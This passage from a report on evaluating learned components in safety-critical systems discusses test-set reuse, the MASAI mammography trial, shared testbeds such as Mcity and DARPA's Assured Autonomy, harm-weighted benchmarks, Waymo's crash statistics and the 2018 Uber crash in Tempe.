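Developers' own test images often contain the same shortcuts as their training images. Developers can also make a good test set unreliable by using it repeatedly. Suppose they train 20 versions of the detector that all miss 5 percent of people, and test each on the same 1,000 images. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring version will, by chance, miss only about 3.7 percent. The developers would probably choose that version and report its score, although it is no better than the others.

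This is one reason to have a separate team collect the final test data and withhold them from the developers. The committee suggests that this team also write its own data requirements instead of collecting more images to meet the developers' requirements. It also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, and considers good agreement between them an important sign that the requirements are valid.

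Agreement could also mean that both teams overlooked the same situations. Two teams in southern California might both forget snow, for example. The overlap between their lists still allows a rough estimate of how many situations both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team lists 40 dangerous situations, the other lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25, or 80. The teams have found 65 between them, so about 15 remain. The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that all situations were equally easy to find. Situations that both teams tend to overlook make the estimate too low.

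### A randomised trial of mammography software

Medicine has much more experience testing a learned component together with its users. Researchers often start with stored scans, which they can collect quickly, but these can't show how doctors will respond to the software. In a prospective trial, researchers fix the plan first and then follow patients. If the trial is also randomised, they choose at random which patients get the new method, so the groups differ in other respects only by chance.

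The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast cancer screening. Its latest results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared two ways of running a screening service and did not compare the software alone with radiologists.

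The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. Counting them takes time, but it reveals many of the cancers that the readers missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts used for most of this table.

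| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The team designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading is non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the trial met that standard. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction in that rate to an 18 percent increase.

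ecancer's headline goes further than this. It rests partly on 43 interval cancers of aggressive types in the AI group and 59 in the control group. The usual approximation gives a ratio of 0.73 with a 95 percent interval from about 0.49 to 1.08, so chance could explain that difference as well.

Showing that a 12 percent reduction is real would take a much larger trial, with about 590,000 women in each group by the formula used for the pedestrian detector. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a programme in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years. If the programme divided them evenly between two groups with interval cancer rates like Sweden's, it could reliably detect a reduction of about 15 percent.

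The stronger result is a 29 percent increase in cancers found at screening, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports alongside a 44 percent reduction in radiologists' reading work. But the 76 extra cancers found at screening came with only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The panel thinks a benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would better show whether patients benefit.

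The researchers had also planned an earlier safety check to test whether cancer detection had fallen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this analysis of the first 80,033 women. The AI group had 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.1. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), but the result was enough to show that detection had not fallen.

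The software had changed by the time the trial's final results appeared. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the trial used version 1.7 of the Transpara program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The shares for interval cancers were almost the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent.

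In MASAI, two radiologists read each mammogram that received the software's highest score, so the new version might send more cancers to a second reader. Stored images can't show whether the readers would then find more of them, because that depends on the whole service. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every release is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to compare versions on stored images first, and to run a new trial when the software's scores or the way readers use them change substantially.

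### What cars can borrow from medicine

A car maker could run a similar trial by activating a new version of the pedestrian brake in a random half of its cars and keeping the current version in the rest. It would define the outcome and an acceptable margin in advance, and plan early checks for harm. It could also switch each car between versions every month in random order, so that each driver and route served as its own comparison. This would remove many of the differences between drivers and roads that complicate observational comparisons of crash rates.

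The main obstacle is the rarity of serious crashes. MASAI's comparison was based on 175 interval cancers. At the fatality rate of US drivers, cars would have to travel about 16 billion miles to produce 175 fatal events. A trial of ordinary size would have to count more common events, such as hard braking or near misses. MASAI gives a reason for caution about such measures, since detection rose by 29 percent but the fall in interval cancers was smaller and uncertain. Similarly, an automatic braking system that detects more pedestrians may not prevent proportionally more collisions.

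Comparison groups are also harder to choose. A car that brakes suddenly affects the driver behind, whose car may have the old version, whereas one woman's mammogram has no effect on another's. Randomising whole towns would capture more of these effects but leave far fewer independent units to compare. Pedestrians also can't agree to take part as patients can. In the Swedish trial a radiologist read every mammogram, but a driver may have less than a second to correct the braking.

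Engineers can put the same dummy in front of the same car a hundred times, change only the dummy's coat, and know each time that the dummy was there, whereas a radiologist can't add a tumour to a healthy woman to see whether the software finds it. For common failures whose causes engineers can reproduce on a track, a designed experiment can therefore provide clearer evidence than a trial on public roads, with much less risk.

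## Shared testbeds and benchmarks

If two companies test their automatic braking systems for pedestrians on their own tracks, with different dummies and in different light, nobody can tell from the results which system is better. On a shared testbed, both companies use the same dummy on the same road. A benchmark, which may consist only of data, allows similar comparisons by fixing the tasks and how they are scored. Sharing also lets outsiders repeat a test, and it spreads the cost of dangerous tests, since few research groups could pay for a closed town or a fighter jet with a safety pilot.

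Even software benchmarks cost money to run. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, limits each benchmark to six hours of computing time, but Ladner and colleagues still describe the cost of running every entry on rented machines as high. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform so that teams could do trial runs on their own servers.

### From recorded images to real aircraft

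The table lists the main types of testbed, from the least realistic to the most.

| Testbed | What testers control | What they measure | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Images and labels | Errors on each image | The effect of the system's actions on what it sees next |
| Common simulator | Everything in the scene | Collisions and distances over whole runs | Real sensors and real physics |
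| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | A simulated world around real computers or actuators | Delays, overloads and hardware faults | Real motion, and often real sensor input |
| Scaled vehicle | A small course and its obstacles | Real motion, with cheap crashes | Full-size weight, speed and traffic |
| Proving ground | Roads, dummies and staged traffic | Stopping distances and collisions of a full-size vehicle | Rare events and ordinary road users |
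| Instrumented aircraft | Flight plan, airspace and safety limits | Real flight, including the loads on the aircraft | Large numbers of trials |

In a dataset such as KITTI, which researchers recorded from a car around Karlsruhe, the next image is the same whether or not the software brakes. A simulator lets the software's actions affect what it senses next. For example, Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* offers a complete software system for an underwater robot, built on existing simulation packages, so other groups do not have to write their own.

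Scaled vehicles cost little to crash, but at the same deceleration they can't match both a full-size car's stopping distance in car lengths and the time its software has to react. Suppose a full-size car 4.5 metres long travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². It stops in 40 metres, or about nine car lengths. A tenth-scale model with the same deceleration has to travel at 6.3 m/s to stop in nine of its own lengths. It then covers one length in 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.22 for the full-size car, so its software has less than a third of the time to react. If the model drives more slowly to give its software more time, it stops in fewer car lengths than the full-size car.

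### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The US defence research agency DARPA built a programme around shared test platforms. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) sets out its four kinds of work: tools for designing and verifying learned components, monitors for use during operation, safety cases that software updates as conditions change, and platforms for testing the other three. The platform teams had to supply simulators and unclassified "challenge problems" to the other teams. They could not also win contracts for the tools, so no team would be tested on problems it had set. However, the tool builders knew the problems in advance and worked closely with the teams that set them.

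The plan covered 2018 to 2022 in three phases. Its illustrative targets included cutting physical trials from between 10,000 and 100,000 to between 10 and 100. By the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below 3 percent. Almost all the confidence in such a system would therefore have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, so the accuracy of their assumptions is critical.

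DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first 18 months on three platforms.

Boeing provided an aircraft that had to taxi along a centreline and avoid obstacles. Teams from Collins Aerospace, SGT and the University of California, Berkeley tried their tools on a ground rig connected to a flight simulator, and then on a small test aircraft. When an obstacle appeared during the live test, the system detected and steered around it. When the testers degraded or covered the camera's view, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

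Researchers at HRL Laboratories first calculated the circumstances in which a learned component might behave unsafely, and confirmed in simulation that these led to unsafe behaviour. They then tested their learned component on an off-road vehicle provided by the US Army, where it sorted laser measurements into ground and everything else so that the vehicle could find obstacles. DARPA says the component satisfied proven mathematical properties and did significantly better than a baseline.

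Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle had to inspect seafloor equipment without a map. With learned components from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, it needed much less time and energy. This made the vehicle more useful, but a faster inspection could be more or less safe than a slow one.

DARPA's account doesn't give the number of trials, failures or false alarms. The demonstrations are good evidence that the tools can run on real machines outside the laboratories that made them, but they don't show how often the tools work. Neema, who managed the programme, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

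The programme also made some of its requirements measurable. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which it funded, studies a taxiing aircraft that uses learned components as sensors. An earlier paper on taxiing, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), requires the aircraft to stay within 2 metres of the centreline. Another team can apply that test without knowing anything about the network. The paper treats obstacle avoidance as a separate property, so an aircraft could meet the 2-metre requirement and still hit an obstacle.

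### What the teams left for others

Some of the programme's most useful products are tools for reproducing earlier work. Karsai's *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* presents Vanderbilt's toolset, which records the data, settings and network version behind every result, so an engineer can rerun any step or find which training images a given version used. In one demonstration, a network steers a tenth-scale car from camera images while another program computes the region the car could reach. If that region touches an obstacle, a fallback controller takes over.

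Vanderbilt's tools also include a monitor for distribution shift. For each new image, the monitor calculates p, the share of calibration images that were at least as unusual. In familiar conditions, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One simple version converts each p into the factor 0.5/√p and multiplies the factors together. An ordinary image with p = 0.5 has a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. An image with p = 0.01 has a factor of 5, so three such images in a row raise the product from 1 to 125.

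If the images are exchangeable, a product that starts at 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, so the monitor can accumulate evidence over many images without raising more and more false alarms. But successive images from one drive are not exchangeable, and a long run of similar but harmless images could also raise an alarm. Karsai lists this as a possible cause.

According to Assured Autonomy, the programme's website, the Collins team worked on contracts for learned components, new verification methods and automatically generated monitors. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* reports that the programme was releasing a toolbox through a public research site, and lists a neural network verification competition among its community activities. Such tools and competitions can remain useful after a programme's own demonstrations end.

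A Boeing project that DARPA also funded is a better example of what a second team can add. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a network to steer an aircraft around another one and back to its route. Training took the equivalent of about three years of flying in a simple simulator. The simulator limited turns to 3 degrees per second, although the real aircraft could manage 5, which left a margin for differences between the simulator and the aircraft.

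When the researchers connected the network directly to the vehicle's controls in more realistic tests, the mismatch between simulated and real motion caused oscillations that had not appeared in the simple simulator. They therefore had the network generate 19 waypoints for the existing autopilot to follow, and added a 20th from the original route.

The network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. In the simulations, the network received the exact positions of both aircraft, and the other aircraft never reacted. The system also flew on a Cessna Caravan in 2021, but Osipychev and colleagues left those results for another paper. They say the network fails often enough to need a monitor supervising it.

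Cofer reports that a Collins team used the verifier Marabou to examine a Boeing collision avoidance network. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Unlike a failure rate from simulations, this result gives engineers a specific behaviour to correct. The check was not fully independent, because Osipychev took part in the analysis, but it did combine Boeing's network with Collins's expertise in verification.

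### Mcity

Mcity is a University of Michigan proving ground in Ann Arbor with streets, junctions, a roundabout and mock building fronts. Feng and colleagues ran their urban track tests there, with a real car in virtual traffic. This mixed-reality method lets testers stage a collision with a virtual lorry without damaging anything. They can also repeat the lorry's movements exactly, which a human driver couldn't do.

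The method leaves out the car's sensors and also requires the simulator to keep up with the car. If the simulator's information is 0.1 seconds old and the two vehicles approach each other at 20 m/s, the software's estimate of the lorry's position is off by 2 metres. That could turn a near miss into a collision, or the reverse, so testers should measure the delay and publish it with the results.

With a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Mcity has added remote access, so researchers can run tests on the track without travelling to Michigan. It has also released a digital copy of the track, so researchers can develop a test in simulation and then run the same test on the real road. This makes replication much easier and lets researchers measure how often the simulation and track results differ.

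The Michigan team has proposed a two-part safety assessment. The first part, like a driving test for people, checks whether the car can handle basic situations such as merging or giving way to a pedestrian. The second puts the car in simulated traffic where dangerous manoeuvres are made more common, and estimates its crash rate using the weighting method of Feng and colleagues.

The first part can reject an incompetent car, but it can't establish that a competent one is safe enough. If a car handles one situation 20 times without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure probability there is still about 14 percent. The second part can support claims of much lower failure rates, as long as the simulated traffic includes the events that cause crashes on real roads.

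When the team assessed Autoware, the open-source driving software failed some of the basic situations and crashed far more often than human drivers do. So the assessment can detect a weak system, but only road data can show whether cars that pass crash less on public roads.

### The X-62A VISTA

Many groups also use the X-62A VISTA, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their safety system. A module made by Lockheed Martin connects the experimental software to the aircraft's own controls. It sends data on the aircraft's motion to the software and translates the software's commands into ones the lower-level controls accept. A team can therefore replace its experimental controller without rewriting the basic flight software.

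Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, controllers trained by reinforcement learning began flying the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over this period. Safety pilots were on board and could switch the learned controller off, but DARPA says they did not need to during the dogfights.

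Those figures are impressive as engineering, because changing flight-critical software usually takes far longer. But the flights are limited evidence of safety. Even 21 flights of unchanged software without a failure would show only that fewer than about 13 percent of flights fail, and each change makes the earlier flights less relevant to the current version. Most of the protection came from the pilots, the closed airspace and the checks before each flight.

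*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A runtime monitor prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a virtual boundary, while a safety pilot watches and can take over at any time. The team plans every scenario and runs it in simulation before flight. The paper also mentions the VISTA, an aircraft that can imitate the dynamics of others.

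The plan also includes separate tests of the monitor, with a scripted controller in place of the network. This is sensible because a well-trained network might never make the mistake that the monitor is there to catch. A script can steer towards the other aircraft at a chosen moment and repeat the manoeuvre exactly on the next flight.

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, tests software first in a digital environment, then on the VISTA in rapid trials with people on board, and finally on uncrewed aircraft for validation. The laboratory's experimentation office covered part of the cost, investing several million dollars. The partners included universities, other government bodies and companies such as Lockheed Martin and Shield AI. An outside group without such a partner would find it hard to repeat the dogfights.

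After the dogfights, Singletary and colleagues used the aircraft for their 2024 tests. The Air Force has since planned an upgrade that includes a radar, which would let researchers test learned controllers that rely on the aircraft's own sensor data.

### Public programmes after Assured Autonomy

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, supports research on rigorous approaches to the safety of autonomous systems. It selected projects from calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a February 2025 workshop for the programme's researchers, mentions no later call, but it is too old to show whether NSF has money for new projects in 2026.

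The workshop's participants wanted competitions or benchmarks covering a variety of safety problems, so that researchers from different fields could compare their approaches. They also argued that safety is a suitable subject for public funding because companies give it less priority, as its value is hard to turn into revenue. The same argument applies to testbeds, since a company that pays for a good public test also helps its competitors.

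*Science of Safe AI* lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, among current standards efforts. The framework helps an organisation decide how to manage risks, but it doesn't provide a common track or test set. NIST has also worked on a testbed for studying how an automated vehicle's sensing, communications and software affect one another. This testbed is closer to what the workshop asked for.

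### Benchmarks that count harm

Most benchmarks count errors as if they were all equally bad. The National Academies committee proposes dividing each task into scenarios and stating how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a tolerable level across a range of scenario mixtures.

Suppose a benchmark for pedestrian detectors has two scenarios, an adult in slow traffic and a child who runs out in front of a faster car. Its designers rate the harm of missing the adult as 1 and the harm of missing the child as 20. The miss rates in the table are invented.

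| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 1% | 3% |
| Running children missed | 20% | 5% |
| People missed per 100, if 1% are running children | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Harm per 100 people, if 1% are running children | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Harm per 100 people, if 10% are running children | 40.9 | 12.7 |

Detector A scores much better than detector B on an ordinary benchmark because it misses fewer than half as many people. When the score includes harm, B is better, and near a school it is better by a factor of three. If the tolerable level of harm were 15 per 100 people, both would pass on the ordinary road but only B would pass near the school. The designers need to check only the lowest and highest shares of children, because a fixed detector's risk changes linearly with that share.

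But the ranking depends on the weight of 20. If the designers had chosen 10, A's harm on the ordinary road would be 3.0 and B's 3.5, and A would win again. Engineers can estimate part of this weight from impact speeds and injury data, but comparing a child's death with several minor injuries is a moral judgement. Benchmark designers should therefore publish their weights and report the results under other reasonable ones.

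The committee wants similar benchmarks for five kinds of learned component: those trained on labelled examples, those trained by reinforcement learning, novelty detectors, detectors of departures from the operational domain, and models of the user. It found few public datasets, and those cover very few safety-critical applications.

Existing benchmarks contain parts of the proposal. KITTI sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their size and how much of them is visible, but a person who is hard to see is not necessarily in more danger. VNN-COMP gives every benchmark the same weight, so proofs about aircraft advisories count no more than proofs about chatbot questions. The 2-metre taxiing requirement treats an aircraft 2.1 metres off the centreline like one that has left the runway. Mcity's assessment comes closest to the proposal because it has separate scenarios and estimates crash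 rates. Its designers could add severities to both.

### Tuning to the test

Once developers know a test, they can improve their scores without making the system safer. A car maker might adjust its automatic braking system until it detects the standard dummy every time, but barely improve its detection of real people. Entrants in VNN-COMP have some room to do the same. The teams propose and discuss the benchmarks before they submit their tools, and they set their own tools' parameters. They also vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark needs the support of at least half the teams to count in the main track. The organisers limit the effect of these votes by scoring the other benchmarks in a second track.

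A 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues provides some evidence of how much a test loses its value once it is known. They collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure closely. The classifiers they tried scored markedly lower on the new images, but those that had done best on the old images mostly still did best. ImageNet was therefore still useful for comparing classifiers after years of reuse. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because engineers need the error rate as well as the ranking, and the error rate changed even though the new images were meant to be like the old ones.

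Keeping test scenarios secret makes it harder for developers to tune a system to them. Suppose an independent body keeps 1,000 scenarios secret and draws 50 at random for each test. A car that fails in 20 of the 1,000 has about a 35 percent chance of passing all 50. If its maker can try five times, with a new draw each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to 89 percent. The body therefore has to limit the number of attempts or count the failures from earlier ones. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair, but the body could publish each set after retiring it.

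Rotating the scenarios in this way also helps cover rare events, which track tests otherwise omit. The body can add a scenario whenever a search in simulation or a crash on the road reveals a rare event. But somebody has to discover the event first, and a track can't reproduce everything. A crowd leaving a stadium in heavy rain, for example, is much harder to stage than a dummy running out from behind a van.

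Control of access to testbeds is a more practical problem. Boeing's most realistic simulator is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that Osipychev and colleagues ran on it. An owner can also refuse access to a competitor or critic, or forbid them to publish poor results. Mcity's remote access and VNN-COMP's public evaluation platform reduce the practical barriers. For physical sites, public funders could go further by requiring grant recipients to offer equal access and let users publish their results.

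The most serious danger of a shared testbed is that every company misses the same hazard. Companies that test separately may each miss something different, such as snow or people in wheelchairs. If they all rely on a test with an upright dummy, every automatic braking system on the market could fail to detect someone who has fallen. Using several testbeds reduces this risk only if different people design them.

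Comparing test results with crash records can reveal such a gap. Swedish researchers did this for Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and awards them stars, and found that cars with more stars protected their occupants better on average in real crashes. A similar study of automatic pedestrian braking would test whether the car models that do best in the test also hit the fewest people per mile. With five models, a worthless test would rank them correctly by chance only once in 120 times. Researchers would have to compare software versions as well as models, because a manufacturer can replace a car's pedestrian detector overnight, whereas the car's structure stays the same after the test.

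## Crash records and incident investigations

Crash records show how a car performs with the people, roads and weather it meets in use, including in situations that no tester thought of. They also show how other road users respond to it, such as whether the driver behind hits it when it brakes.

Crash records come too late to justify first use, because the cars must already be on the road to produce them. Waymo, the company with the largest driverless taxi service in the US, estimates that human drivers in its areas have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and reached that distance only in 2024. If its cars had been no better than the average driver, they would have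 had about three such crashes over that distance.

### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
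|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rates. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it depends on only three crashes.

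Waymo updates these figures regularly, using methods from two peer-reviewed studies by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Their second study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at junctions showed the largest reduction relative to the benchmarks, and no type showed a statistically significant increase.

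The breakdown by crash type also helps in assessing ghost braking, because a car that often brakes for nothing should be hit from behind more often. In the latest data, 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were between the front of one vehicle and the back of another. Human drivers would have had 169 such crashes. Waymo's cars may still brake unnecessarily at times, but not often enough to raise this rate above the human one.

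### How the human benchmark works

The human crash rates come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Kusano and colleagues kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways, then made two adjustments.

The first adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes, so the benchmark uses the recorded number divided by 0.68. The second adjustment accounts for location. Waymo's taxis spend much of their time in dense districts where people crash more, so the benchmark weights each part of a city by its share of Waymo's mileage.

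Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's figures count its own crashed cars, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles too. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

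### Whether the mileage is enough to compare deaths

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, allow a rough check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

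At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had been in no more than one, the difference would be statistically significant. With two, it would not be, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes through the end of 2024. News reports describe two in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then hit him. If those are the only two, Waymo's fatal crash rate could be anywhere from 96 percent below the human rate to about 20 percent above it, so Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its rate is lower.

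Crash data may soon be enough to show that a driverless fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, if the true reduction is large. If the fleet's rate is 80 percent lower, there is an 80 percent chance that the data would show a reduction after about 330 million miles. Waymo drove 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. But if the true reduction is 50 percent, the comparison needs about 1.1 billion miles, which would take Waymo four more years at that pace.

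### Objections and an independent check

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies, and the company gains from good results. The company responds that it publishes its mileage and the federal report number of every crash so others can repeat the analysis. This makes arithmetic errors and selective counting easier to catch, but outsiders still have to trust the mileage figures.

Teoh and colleagues provide the best outside check so far, although their paper is a preprint. They read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. This let them avoid the correction for unreported crashes. Two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They judged 78 percent of the 736 crashes too minor to report.

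That left Waymo with 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent). The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). For seven of the 64 crashes, the reports don't record whether anyone was hurt. Even if someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72 percent.

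The check is not fully independent. It relies on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions that the companies wrote, and two of its authors had helped Waymo researchers write guidelines for such studies. But they had no stake in the company's success, and a different method gave a similar answer.

The largest disagreement is about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police may explain the small difference. The choice of benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains about 40 percent of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark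 towards the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's choice seems fairer for its cars, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which benchmark is used. With either one, Waymo has at least 75 percent fewer injury crashes in the city.

Unreported human crashes are a fairly small problem for comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries contain no such correction, so any unreported crashes there make human drivers look safer than they are.

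Differences in roads are harder to control for. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. Limiting the benchmark to ordinary streets in the same areas partly addresses this, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform in snow or on roads elsewhere. The official mileage figures are also annual averages, so nobody can adjust for time of day. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 41 percent happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

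Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and often empty. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covers insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Thirty-one of the 64 cars that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which must lower the injury rate somewhat. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deployed them fell by the same 82 percent.

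The software changed throughout the period, so the totals average over many versions. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that dividing them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. A rough division is possible by subtracting the totals in Waymo's previous edition, which ran to March 2026. This leaves about 27 injury crashes in the next 51 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 before. These rates show no sign of a decline in safety, but three months can include several versions, and a fault in one of them could easily be hidden in the total.

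One company's crash record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while those of Cruise, a General Motors company, crashed much more often. Both samples were small, about a million miles for Waymo and less for Cruise. No comparable rates exist for later years because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. This can show which types make up an unusually large share of driverless cars' crashes, but a company's cars could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often.

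Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't make a car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to meet.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

An investigation of a single crash can show why the car crashed, which a crash rate doesn't, but it can't show how often the same thing would happen again.

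On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental software and a human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software inferred.

| Seconds before impact | What the software inferred | What it did |
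|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Continued |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, in alternation | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle moving into the car's path | Began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | A collision it could no longer avoid | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

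The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s. With the half-second delay and moderate braking from the fallback example, it would have needed 50 metres to stop, so it had to react at least 2.5 seconds before impact. It detected the woman more than 5 seconds before. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

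Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. During that second the operator was supposed to check the danger and take over, but she had been looking at a phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking system on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17.

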